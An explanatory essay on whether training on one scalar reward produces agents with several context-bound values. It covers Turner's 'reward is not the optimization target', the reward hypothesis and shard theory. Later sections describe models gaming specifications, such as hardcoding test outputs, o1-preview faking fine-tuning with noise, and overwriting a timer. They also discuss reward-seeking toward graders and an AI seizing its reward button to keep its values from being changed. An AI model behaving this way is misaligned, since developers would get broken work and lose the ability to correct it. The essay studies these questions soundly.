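# Whether training on a single scalar signal produces agents with plural values

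## Rewards, motives and what "several values" means

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring its actions and changing it so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. The score is a *scalar reward*, a single number that doesn't specify what was good or bad about the action. The trained agent might value only the reward, or one other thing that went along with the reward during training. It might instead value several things, each for its own sake and some only in certain situations. Which of these happens affects how the agent will act in situations its training never covered.

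Take a robot that tidies an office. It gets +1 for each can it drops in the bin, −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to carry it to the charger, and 0 otherwise. The *return* of an action is the sum of the rewards that follow it, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where γ, the discount, lies between 0 and 1. Let it be 0.9, let the battery be nearly empty, and look three steps ahead. If the robot fetches a nearby can, it earns 1 and then runs flat, for a return of 1 − 2.7 = −1.7. If it spends two steps charging and then fetches the can, the return is 0.81.

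The robot's *policy* is its learned mapping from situations to actions. At first the policy is close to random. *Policy gradient* methods train it by making actions followed by high return more probable in similar situations. The robot gradually learns to charge when its battery is low and fetch cans when its battery is full. It never receives a reward for charging itself, but charging becomes likely because the robot goes on to collect cans, which are rewarded.

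The finished robot might want cans in the bin, a full battery, a rising score, or not to be carried. Its training record is consistent with each of these and with most combinations of them.

### Three things called value

Three literatures use the word "value" differently. In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the return a learner can expect from it, so sitting at the charger has a high value even though the reward there is zero. In psychology and everyday speech, a value is a *motive*, meaning an internal state that steers an agent toward some outcome or kind of action. This definition doesn't require feelings. In ethics, value is what is in fact good. The robot could correctly estimate the charger's value as 0.81, seek the charger only as a way to collect more cans, and do no good by collecting them because nobody uses the office.

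The dispute over plural values is about *ultimate motives*, which an agent has for their own sake and not as means to something else. *Motivational monism* is the view that an agent has one ultimate motive, and *motivational pluralism* is the view that it has more than one. The best-known form of monism is psychological egoism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as the claim that each person has "but one ultimate aim: her own welfare". Pluralism can be true without altruism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* gives the example of a malevolent desire for an enemy's destruction, which is neither self-interested nor altruistic. A person who wants both that and their own comfort as ends in themselves has more than one ultimate motive.

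The *reward-seeker*, an agent that pursues reward for its own sake even if the task is left undone, is the reinforcement learner closest to an egoist. But a robot whose only goal is to get cans into bins is equally a monist.

### Weak and strong plurality

"Several motives" can mean two quite different things. Suppose the robot ranks outcomes by a sum,

$$U = w_1 \cdot \text{cans} + w_2 \cdot \text{charge},$$

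with fixed weights. If a full charge counts for twice as much as a can, the robot will give up one can for a charge, but not three, and it will make the same trade in every room on every day. This is *weak plurality*: several terms, fixed exchange rates, one ranking. Someone could fairly call it a single motive with two parts, and little would hang on the choice of words.

Under *strong plurality*, motives do not trade off at a fixed rate, so no single table of weights determines all of an agent's decisions. Each motive is a *context-bound value*, an ultimate motive that influences decisions strongly in some situations and weakly or not at all in others. When a can is in view, the pull toward cans determines what the robot does, and when the battery light comes on, the pull toward the charger does.

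Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, describe something like this in the mammalian brain. A frontal region may well encode a "common currency" for comparing options, but the exchange rate between that currency and drives such as hunger and thirst shifts with context. This doesn't show strong plurality, because one stable ranking can include the rule that water matters more when one is thirsty. A hiker who packs water at breakfast, before getting thirsty, is acting on such a ranking. A better sign would be a mismatch between choices made in advance and choices made on the spot. The robot could be asked to decide now, with cans in view, what it will do once the battery light is on. If it has one ranking that takes circumstances into account, and it knew the facts when it planned, its later choice should match the plan. If its motives are strongly plural, it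 may plan by the weights of one context and then act by the weights of another.

### What behaviour can reveal

Watching an agent will not settle how many motives it has, because for any history of behaviour there is a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number) that ranks exactly that history highest. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes this point, following the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. A companion page, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, adds the example of a creature that only twitches, which also maximises some utility function if one can choose the function afterwards. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) gives the limiting case: under a constant utility function, which scores all outcomes the same, every variable in a system counts as an optimal agent, so the description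 predicts nothing about what the system will do.

A monist can always find some function that the robot's behaviour maximises, so finding one doesn't show that the robot has a single value. The various things the robot goes after might all be means to one end, so a pluralist needs more than a list of them to show that it has several values.

Behaviour is still some evidence about an agent if we add assumptions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) assumes that a system is competent and acts optimally on some model of the world, and derives bounds on what the system believes and how it will act in settings nobody has observed. These bounds rule out some possibilities but leave more than one. A theory for predicting motives from training would also help, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, describes such a theory as something that would be an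 important advance.

Useful tests distinguish between two possible motives. During the robot's training, cans in the bin and a rising score always came together, so an experimenter has to separate them. The robot could be given a choice between two doors, one leading to cans that no longer score and the other to a score that rises without cans. To find out whether the robot values charging for its own sake, the experimenter can fit a battery that never runs down and see whether the robot still visits the charger. To tell strong plurality from weak, the experimenter can offer the same trade between cans and charge in several rooms, with equal stakes, and see whether the rate at which the robot trades them changes.

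Some pairs of motives are still hard to separate, as in experiments on human egoism. Experimenters can easily remove a helper's payment, but they have a much harder time removing the warm feeling that comes with having helped, so a defender of egoism can always say that the person helped to get that feeling.

### Whether one number can express several goods

People often confuse the question about motives with a related one, whether a single number can *express* everything a designer might care about. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave the classic affirmative answer with his *reward hypothesis* that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of one received number.

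Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to find exactly when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries between histories. A reward for each step, computed from that step alone, can express the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- Completeness. Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good. Being equally happy with an apple and a banana is fine. Having no way to compare justice with mercy is not.
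- Transitivity. Preferences don't run in circles.
- Independence. Anyone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to the same flip between B and C.
- Continuity. If A is better than B and B better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. An absolute priority, which no amount of anything else can outweigh, breaks this condition.
- Temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same experience *t* in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(*t*), and does nothing else to it.

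The first four are the standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee a utility function *u* over whole histories. The fifth is new, and it is what allows the utility of a history to break up into rewards for single steps:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where *t · h* is the experience *t* followed by the history *h*.

Sensible goals can violate these conditions. Bowling and colleagues discuss goals with a side constraint, which can be illustrated by a taxi company with invented numbers. The company wants as many trips as possible, provided that its average energy balance isn't negative. A fast plan yields 10 trips and a balance of −1, and a slow plan yields 4 trips and a balance of 0, so the company prefers the slow plan. Now mix each plan half and half with a day of charging, which yields no trips and a balance of +2. Both mixtures meet the constraint,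 and the company now prefers the fast one because it averages 5 trips rather than 2. This reversal violates independence, so no single reward can represent the company's goal.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, had identified another sort of failure. Suppose an agent's task is to do in the second room the opposite of whatever it did in the first. No reward that depends only on the current room and action can express this, although Bowling and colleagues note that giving the agent a suitable memory fixes the problem. *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, by Skalse and Abate, proves that no scalar step-by-step reward can express certain multi-objective, risk-averse and modal tasks. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among the assumptions that the field should relax. Researchers disagree less than these titles suggest.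 Everyone accepts that scalar reward cannot express some describable tasks, and the remaining dispute is over whether a preference that breaks one of the five conditions should count as a goal.

None of this determines what a learner will want. Bowling and colleagues separately treat the case in which a designer has the preferences and the learner only receives the reward. In that case, the theorem is about the designer's preferences. An agent with strongly plural motives would probably violate completeness or independence, in which case no single reward could express its motives, but a single reward could still have produced them. Abel and colleagues leave this question open and call for work on whether reward can induce "the right kinds of attributes of cognition, not just behavior".

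The exchange over "Reward is Enough" comes close to the same confusion. In that 2021 paper, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward", as quoted by Vamplew and colleagues. Their example is an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do that very well, it might have to learn to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help and even found a company. This is a claim about abilities, that one simple reward in a rich enough world produces many skills. It could do so whether the agent wants pebbles, reward or a dozen other things.

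Vamplew and colleagues argue that a single number carries too little information and that designers should use a vector with one entry for each objective. Silver and colleagues had said that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, but Vamplew and colleagues answer that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose one driving style scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, a second scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and a third scores 4 on both. For any weights that add up to 1, at least one of the first two styles gets 5 or more, while the balanced style gets 4. A passenger who cares about the lower of the two scores would choose the balanced style. The objection holds against weighted sums but not against scalar rewards in general, because a reward given at the end of each trip and equal to the lower score would also favour the balanced style. Vamplew and colleagues'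 other case, an objective with absolute priority, violates continuity and is harder to answer.

Vamplew and colleagues also warn that an agent which maximises one number without limit would be dangerous. They assume that training on the number yields an agent that maximises it, which is the point in question. More importantly, they concede that a learner that receives only a scalar might construct several internal reward signals of its own. They doubt that engineers should count on this, since the learner would have to modify its own internal structure, and they would rather build the objectives in by hand. People who expect scalar training to produce plural values think that something like this happens without anyone planning it.

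### When a reward mixes means with ends

A reward function can also misstate its designer's goals by rewarding the steps toward them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case the assistant would do better to find her a healthier ice cream. A common way of learning a reward function from people's choices doesn't distinguish the two cases. It assumes that people consider only the rewards within the stretches of behaviour they are choosing between, but people also consider what comes afterwards. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data on choices between single steps, the method can return the person's estimate of future reward as the reward itself.

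The damage can be severe even when the mixing is slight. Their example has three states. A common state has reward 0 and takes a long time to leave, an intermediate state has reward −1, and a goal state has a large reward *M*, after which the agent returns to the common state. Let *M* be 100, and let leaving the common state take 100 steps on average. A full round then lasts about 102 steps and earns 99, or nearly 1 per step. Suppose the learned reward for the intermediate state is 5, a twentieth of *M*. A full round then earns about 1 per step under the learned reward, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays there forever and receives a true reward of −1 at every step, the worst result possible.

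The same thing could happen to the office robot if its owners added a small bonus for docking. The number of things a designer wants, the number that are rewarded and the number the learner ends up wanting can all differ, and you can't infer one from another.

### The argument for plural values

The argument that training on a single scalar reward gives a learner several values starts with how reward changes the learner.

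1. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it. It does not tell the learner what to want.
2. It strengthens them mainly in the contexts in which they were active.
3. Different things earn reward in different contexts.
4. So several context-bound values form.
5. Neither further training nor reflection merges them into one.

The computations that steer the robot toward cans become more active when cans are in view, and those that steer it toward the charger become more active when the battery is low. Shard theory, a proposal about how learners acquire values, calls such context-activated computations *shards*. The first premise rests on how training works. The reward sets the size and direction of a change to the learner, but the learner need not perceive or think about the reward.

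The fourth line is meant to follow from the three above it, but it needs further support. Those three are also compatible with a robot that has learned one general aim and treats cans and chargers as means to it, so a defender has to explain why training would favour separate motives over a single aim. The fifth line is a separate claim, because someone could accept that a learner has various context-bound values early in training and still expect them to merge as it trains on more varied tasks, or as it becomes able to notice and address conflicts between its motives.

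Defenders of the argument use people as examples. Shard theorists look mainly at how rewards in the brain lead a person to care about something, such as dogs, during a single lifetime. They also use human evolution, a looser comparison, to dispute the assumption that selecting for a thing yields an agent that wants it. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but it produced people who want food, company, status and their children's happiness, and who seldom think about spreading their genes.

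## How reward shapes a learner without becoming its goal

The standard reinforcement learning textbook, which Sutton co-wrote, describes the field as learning to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". This phrase leaves open what does the maximising. Training changes a learner so that it earns more reward, so it's fair to say that the training process maximises reward. Whether the trained learner also chooses its actions in order to get reward is a separate question. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that it generally doesn't, and the first premise of the argument for plural values comes largely from this essay. Turner has a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory and says he once believed the opposite.

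### What one update does

The essay is about policy gradient methods. Their basic update, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

- θ stands for the learner's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and Δθ is the change to them.
- π(*a* | *s*) is the policy, the probability that the learner takes action *a* in situation *s*.
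- ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the log-probability of that action fastest.
- *R* is the score. If the task ends after one action, it is the reward, and otherwise it is the return.
- *b* is a baseline, often the learner's average score so far, so that the update depends on whether the action did better or worse than usual.
- α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps.

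*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) defines a language model's situation as the question plus the text written so far, and its action as the next token (a word or part of one). In the paper's graph-search task, a short piece of code extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with the true path. The result becomes *R* in the update but is never part of the model's input.

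A simplified office robot has two contexts. In context 1 a can is in view, and in context 2 the battery light is on. In each context one action pays off (picking up the can, driving to the charger) and the alternative doesn't. Give the action that pays off in context *k* a logit *c*ₖ, which is a raw preference score, and give the alternative a logit of 0. The probability of the action that pays off is then

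$$\pi = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c_k}}$$

and the gradient of log π with respect to *c*ₖ is 1 − π. Both logits start at 0, so the robot chooses by coin flip.

Let α = 1, *R* = 1 and *b* = 0. If the robot picks up a can in context 1, the update adds 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 to *c*₁, and the probability of picking up the next can rises from 0.50 to 0.62. A second rewarded can adds 0.38 and raises the probability to 0.71. *c*₂ doesn't change, because it doesn't affect what the robot does in context 1, so the robot's choice when its battery light comes on is still 50/50.

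The reward entered this calculation only as a multiplier, so a reward of 2 would have had the same effect as a reward of 1 with the learning rate doubled. The formula for the policy contains no *R*, so deleting the reward function after training would not change the robot's behavior.

The common claim that reward strengthens the computations that led to it is slightly too strong, as the example also shows. Before the first update, the robot had no leaning toward cans. It picked the action by chance, and the update created the leaning. Turner originally made the same claim in the essay, but in November 2022 he corrected it to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In a large network, the gradient adjusts any weights that would have made the action more probable, including some that did little to cause it. Turner still expects new learning to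 build on old. For example, someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals in general.

The formula gives less support to the second premise, that reward works mainly in the contexts where it arrives, because I separated the contexts by giving each its own parameter.

Suppose the robot also has a shared parameter *w*, a general readiness to approach things, which adds to the logit in both contexts. Now *w* and *c*₁ each rise by 0.5 after the same first can. The probability in context 1 goes to 0.73, and the probability of driving to the charger goes to 0.62, although the robot has never been rewarded for driving there. Neural networks share most of their weights across situations, so how far a reward's effects spread beyond one context depends on what the network has learned to treat as similar.

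### Turner's argument

Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it earns plenty of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. This definition is based on the agent's choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally.

In Turner's main example, you go out for pizza with friends, and the taste releases reward in your brain. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the reward, making them more likely in similar situations. You might have been thinking that it would be fun to see your friends, that the pizza shop was nearby, or that the slice was close to your mouth and you should take a bite. None of these thoughts is about reward, so strengthening them doesn't make you think about reward. If you had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would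 have strengthened that thought too, which Turner describes as a path to wireheading.

The other example is an AI that puts trash in a can while a person presses a button to reward it. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something anyone would want. Suppose the AI works out that if it pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press it again. It has no evident reason to press it, because training has strengthened its thoughts about trash and none about the button. If it wants trash put away, it has a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would turn the AI into something that no longer puts trash away. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope adds that the AI might still seize the button, but it would do so to stop anyone from changing its existing values.

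The point about avoiding the button applies only to an agent that already wants something else and can foresee the effects of training. It helps explain why an established motive might last, but not why the earliest motives would be about trash.

In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner separates three claims in the original essay:

- Reward is not an agent's goal by definition.
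- In realistic settings, reward functions do not represent goals.
- Systems trained by reinforcement learning will not mainly pursue the reward signal.

The update formula alone establishes the claim about definitions, but the claim has had opponents. Turner reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave a talk describing trained agents as reward maximisers and was incredulous when Turner disagreed. One commenter suspected Bengio only meant that training searches for a policy with high reward, which is true, but Turner was fairly sure he meant that the trained policies themselves maximise reward.

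The claim that reward functions don't represent goals is less convincing as stated. Turner sees a reward function as a schedule of reinforcement and points out that engineers often reward intermediate steps they don't value in themselves. But when a designer's preferences meet Bowling and colleagues' five conditions, the reward can both represent what the designer wants and act as a multiplier in the update.

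The remaining claim is a prediction about trained systems, and the main objections are to this one.

### Exploration and selection

Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge on a policy with the highest possible return. One of them, value iteration, estimates a value for every state and repeatedly updates each estimate from those of neighbouring states. With a discount of 0.9, a state whose next action yields 100 is worth 100, the state before it 90, and the state before that 81. Ten steps back, the value is still 35, far more than the 1 for a nearby can. The agent will therefore cross the building to tamper with its reward if doing so yields the 100.

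Some proofs guarantee that a reinforcement learner will eventually find the policy that maximizes its reward. Turner argues that if this guarantee held for real learners, your own learning algorithm could force you to travel across the world to take cocaine. The proofs assume conditions that fail in practice, in particular that the learner explores enough. For example, a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

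A small calculation shows how much depends on exploration. Give the robot a third option, a button that pays 100, and let it start with a one-in-a-million chance of pressing it, splitting the rest evenly between picking up the can and driving past. If each action has its own logit, the average change to an action's logit per step is

$$\alpha\,\pi(a)\,(R_a - \bar{R})$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward under the current policy. That comes to about 0.25 for the can and 0.0001 for the button. The robot becomes a can collector, and its chance of ever trying the button shrinks as it does. But if it does press the button once, the update adds about 100 to that action's logit, and from then on it will press the button practically every time.

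Policy gradients can produce an agent that pursues reward instead of the task, and this may depend on whether the agent happens to press its reward button while exploring early in training. Turner considers this case and advises keeping the button out of the agent's reach until it can foresee what pressing it would do. That is sensible advice, but it implies that the outcome depends on how people set up the training.

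Another objection is that training selects for agents that get high reward, and so presumably for agents that want it. Turner replies that selecting for something need not produce an agent that pursues it, and gives evolution as a counterexample. Turner adds that training that selects for reward selects equally for whatever coincides with it. If an agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal.

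Reward can shape a learner without becoming its goal when the goal it does learn matches reward perfectly. Suppose a programming model trains on 100 tasks, and 5 of them have faulty tests that reject correct code. A model that always writes correct code passes 95, while one that works out what the tests accept can pass all 100, so selection favours the second model. Its goal might still be to pass tests, which is itself only a correlate of reward, but training does select against imperfect correlates.

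Training on varied tasks may also make an agent more likely to value reward. Turner notes that if an agent is trained to solve mazes and write sonnets, both tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward, while motives specific to one task are strengthened only by that task. *Physics of RL* later presents a toy model of this effect.

### Agents that plan

AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its world and chooses the actions with the highest expected total future reward. Nobody can build it, because it needs unlimited computation. Turner agrees that AIXI would take control of its own reward, but doubts that any real training process converges to AIXI.

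Practical planners are harder to dismiss. The writer Gwern Branwen asked how a program could be said not to optimise reward if it searches ahead for the moves with the highest reward. Turner agreed that such a program does optimise reward if it chooses its moves mainly by searching. In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust a policy directly without using a model to predict the results of actions.

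Turner and Gwern disagreed about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, which searches ahead and uses a neural network to estimate who is winning at the end of each line of play. Turner argued that the network could have learned to favour something that had correlated with reward, such as capturing pieces. Gwern answered that the network is only a shortcut for a longer search, and that deeper search corrects its mistakes. When programs of this type are ahead, they give up pieces or territory to make the win safer, because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

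Gwern's evidence shows that these programs don't value pieces for their own sake. It doesn't show that they value reward over winning, because in Go the reward records who won, and no move can change that record except by winning. AIXI, by contrast, receives its reward as an observation, so a plan that forges the observation scores as well as one that earns the reward. A planner that applies a fixed scoring rule to predicted board positions gains nothing by forging observations.

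Gwern's other objection is more damaging, because it applies even to model-free training. Suppose a network must choose between two slot machines, one of which usually pays. If the network has no inputs and training teaches it to choose the left machine, it will keep choosing left after someone swaps the machines. But if it has a memory, receives its past rewards as input, and is trained with many swaps, it can learn to switch machines after a few losses, with no further change to its weights. If the good machine pays 80% of the time, the bad one 20%, and a swap has a 1% chance before each pull, an ideal player who starts out sure of having the good machine should switch after four losses in a row.

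This slot-machine player was trained with a model-free method, yet it tracks reward while it acts. The update formula never passes reward to the policy, but the policy can still receive reward as an observation. Restricting the thesis to policy gradients therefore narrows the training methods it covers, but not what those methods can produce. The example doesn't show whether the network *wants* reward, because the network never has to choose between reward and some other task.

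Seth Herd, who has studied dopamine and human decision-making, argues that smart planners in general will pursue reward. People plan their important decisions, and Herd thinks they aim at reward when they do, but badly. But people give up their lives for others, and they usually say they would refuse to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would simulate a life of wonderful experiences. Herd's explanation is that imagining the family left behind produces a prediction of negative reward strong enough to outweigh all the pleasures to come.

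On this account, though, the person chooses by how they now feel about what would happen to their family, not by which future has the most reward, and those feelings came from past learning. That is close to what Turner predicts. Turner concedes that some people value reward itself, and guesses in a footnote that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza over the pizza itself if they could have only one. (Turner doesn't think pleasure and the brain's reward signal are the same thing.) In 2022, Turner thought intelligent agents would have some weaker, secondary values around reward, so on that view reward can be one of an agent's several values.

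### Learners that already know about reward

Turner has withdrawn one of his arguments. He had argued that thoughts about reward would have to be present early in training to become an agent's main motive, but that an agent doesn't know what reward is at that stage. By the time it found out, it would already care about other things, much as people come to value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. When asked why an early agent wouldn't think "if putting trash away will lead to reward, then do it", Turner replied that an agent working in a blue room might as well think about making the wall blue.

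Before reinforcement learning begins, language models have already learned from text about reward, graders and AI systems that chase high scores. Turner accepts in a 2025 essay that reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward that a model already has. Turner adds that models may have picked up the stereotype that smart AIs want reward and may act it out, and that developers could probably train a model to prioritise reward if they tried. Since 2022, Turner has come to think direct pursuit of reward more likely, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

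The comparison with blue walls also fails because guessing what a grader will check often helps a model earn reward, while guessing the colour of a wall doesn't. Some models guess what a grader will check without being prompted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 that speculated about what a grader probably checks.

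A model's starting probabilities can determine which way of reasoning becomes dominant. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic. Suppose a model reasons about the task in 9% of its attempts and about the grader in 1%, and that both approaches receive a reward of 1 while all other attempts receive 0. The formula for the average change gives a rise per step of 0.081 in the logit for reasoning about the task and 0.009 in the logit for reasoning about the grader. The gap between them therefore widens, although both approaches receive the same reward. If pretraining had reversed the two percentages, the same rewards would have favoured reasoning about the grader.

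So after Turner's revision, the first premise can no longer support an argument from the mechanism alone that a language model's motives will be about something other than reward.

### Specification gaming

Language models often cheat on their tasks, and many people take this as proof that they want reward. Google DeepMind (2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. A student who copies another's homework to get the right answers is doing this, and so is a programming model that hardcodes the outputs a test expects instead of writing a working function.

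Turner replies that the usual name for such behaviour, "reward hacking", runs two things together. One is finding an unintended solution. The other is trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function. Turner holds that what people have observed is almost entirely specification gaming, so it doesn't count against the thesis. The difference shows in what three programming models, each with a single motive, would do:

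| What the model wants | Tests are correct | Tests reject correct code | It can edit its recorded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working code | Writes working code | Writes working code and fails | Leaves the record alone |
| Passing tests | Writes working code | Hardcodes the expected outputs | Leaves the record alone |
| Reward | Writes working code | Hardcodes the expected outputs | Edits the record |

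Hardcoding is evidence against the first motive, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two. A model's writing "to get higher reward, I should do X" doesn't help much either. Turner points out that the model could be speaking loosely about doing well, imitating how AIs talk in the training text, seeking reward as a means to some other end, or valuing reward in itself.

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) adds that cheating doesn't show that training rewarded cheating, since models can learn to game tests after training with perfectly accurate labels or on documents about reward hacking. The evaluation group METR, for example, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. After several failed attempts, o1-preview had the script copy the original model and add random noise to simulate fine-tuning. This behaviour alone doesn't reveal which reward,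 if any, produced it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) likewise distinguishes a rote habit of hardcoding answers from the pursuit of reward.

Turner is right, then, that specification gaming doesn't refute the thesis. But the reply relies on a narrower idea of reward-seeking than the 2022 definition. When a test rejects correct code, a model must choose between completing the task with correct code and getting reward by hardcoding. A model that reliably hardcodes in such cases meets the 2022 definition, at least for those tasks, unless passing the tests *is* the task. The 2025 essay avoids this result by focusing on whether the model pursues the reward signal for its own sake, a motive that can't be inferred from its choice between the two programs.

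The boundary is also unclear in some cases. Commenters on the 2025 essay discussed a model that was told to minimise a function's running time and overwrote the timer so that it returned zeros. One thought this looked like tampering with the reward. Another replied that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, so the model had faked the evidence without changing the reward function. Another commenter thought that models like OpenAI's o3 really want to "solve the task", but only in certain coding contexts, and in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. This commenter also thought the models probably wouldn't short-circuit their reward if they could.

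The distinction between wanting to pass tests and wanting reward matters a good deal for the question of plural values. A model that wants reward can act on that motive in every task, whereas one that wants to pass tests needs other motives when it writes a poem or comforts a user. Some commenters doubted that the distinction matters in practice, since both motives lead to the same behaviour unless the model can access the recorded reward.

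Behaviour that follows a model's beliefs about the grader is stronger evidence of reward-seeking than hardcoding is, and Højmark and colleagues found such behaviour in versions of o3 without safety training. Their definition of reward-seeking is broader than Turner's because it includes models that please the grader only as a means to another end, such as avoiding modification. They also allow reward-seeking to vary with context. A model might rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat and think about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. If such a model valued the grader's approval for its own sake, that would be a context-bound value like any other.

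## How values tied to particular contexts could form

The policy-gradient formula explains how a single reward changes a policy, but not why thousands of these changes should leave a learner with several motives instead of one. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published in 2022, is the fullest attempt to explain why. It is mainly a theory of how people come to value things, though Pope and Turner expect artificial learners to develop values in much the same way.

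*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, uses the example of a friend's smile. When you tell a joke and your friend smiles, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, as in Turner's pizza example. After this happens enough times, you have a friendship shard, which affects your decisions mostly when friends are around or on your mind.

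### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner assume that the cortex, the outer part of the brain that does most perceiving and planning, learns mostly from scratch. Its local wiring starts out roughly random, and genes don't install finished circuits for recognising a dog or fearing death. They argue that each brain has to learn the concept of death and probably stores it in a different place from other brains, so the genome would have no way to locate the concept and attach fear to it.

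They also assume that the brain trains itself by prediction. For instance, it might guess what is at the edge of your vision and correct the guess when you look. This *self-supervised learning* needs no reward, and it gives a child a world model, a working picture of where things are and what will happen next.

The remaining assumption is that simple innate circuits below the cortex supply rewards. They respond to crude signals, such as sugar on the tongue, and can't identify which thought led to the reward. David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview of the research programme, suggests that such circuits could plausibly strengthen whatever computations ran in the last thirty seconds and weren't running just before that. Such an imprecise rule strengthens many computations at once. Random twitches soon disappear because they don't reliably come before the next reward, but anything that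 makes the reward even slightly more likely can stay.

### From a reflex to a plan

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who learns to like juice. At first the baby doesn't know what a juice pouch is. Its arm jerks, the straw ends up in its mouth, and it tastes sugar. The reward strengthens whatever was active in the cortex, including the connection between the sight of the pouch and the movement of the arm. After a few repetitions, the baby reflexively reaches for a pouch when one is in front of it.

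Then somebody moves the pouch behind the baby. The reflex no longer helps, because it only works when the pouch is in view. But by learning to predict, the baby has come to model objects as existing even when out of sight, so its world model still contains the pouch. Eventually the baby turns round, finds the pouch and drinks, and the reward strengthens the link between "the juice is behind me" and turning round. From then on, a belief about where the juice is can trigger the behaviour, even when the baby can't see it.

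An older child can imagine several courses of action and predict how each will end. When the child imagines walking to the kitchen and predicts juice there, circuits built by earlier rewards activate and make the child more likely to go. If the trip leads to juice, the reward strengthens that influence on planning. Pope and Turner call the influence a *bid*, a metaphor for neural activity that has, in the past, made plans leading to juice more likely to be chosen. The reaching, the turning round and the bidding for kitchen trips together make up the juice-shard, and each is a *subshard*.

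If the child, now grown up, is offered an electrode that stimulates the sugar-reward circuit directly, their world model may correctly predict that it would activate this circuit far more than juice ever has. But the computations that reward strengthened were about juice, and the same world model predicts that people with such electrodes don't drink much of it. So the juice-shard steers the person away from wireheading. Udell argues that people avoid heroin because they can foresee that it would change what they want, much as Turner explained an AI's avoidance of its reward button. As with the pizza, though, reward also strengthens any thoughts about the pleasure to come, so the person may value that pleasure alongside juice.

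According to shard theory, people form many narrow values, or shards, instead of one general aim because of the order in which they develop. A baby can't represent its own welfare, or "whatever my reward circuits respond to", so its first rewards can strengthen only narrow computations. By the time the child could form a general aim, its shards already influence what it does and therefore which rewards it gets. Udell gives the adult example of a student who turns down a place at a top law school because corporate law would strengthen an egoistic streak the student dislikes.

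The argument from developmental order applies better to babies than to language models, which have read about all kinds of general aims before they receive their first reward. In humans, however, sugar and smiles act through different innate circuits, so a person's separate values might come from several kinds of reward rather than from one reward earned in several contexts. How strongly the human case supports the argument therefore depends on whether the brain combines its rewards into one number before learning from them.

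### How several shards settle on one plan

A child with a juice-shard, a friendship-shard and a dozen others still has only one body, so the shards must somehow produce one plan. Pope and Turner describe this as bidding but leave the arithmetic open. A simple version would be

$$\text{support}(p \mid c) = \sum_i a_i(c)\, v_i(p)$$

where *a*ᵢ(*c*) is how active shard *i* is in context *c*, and *v*ᵢ(*p*) is how much of the thing that shard favours the world model expects from plan *p*. The child carries out the plan with the most support.

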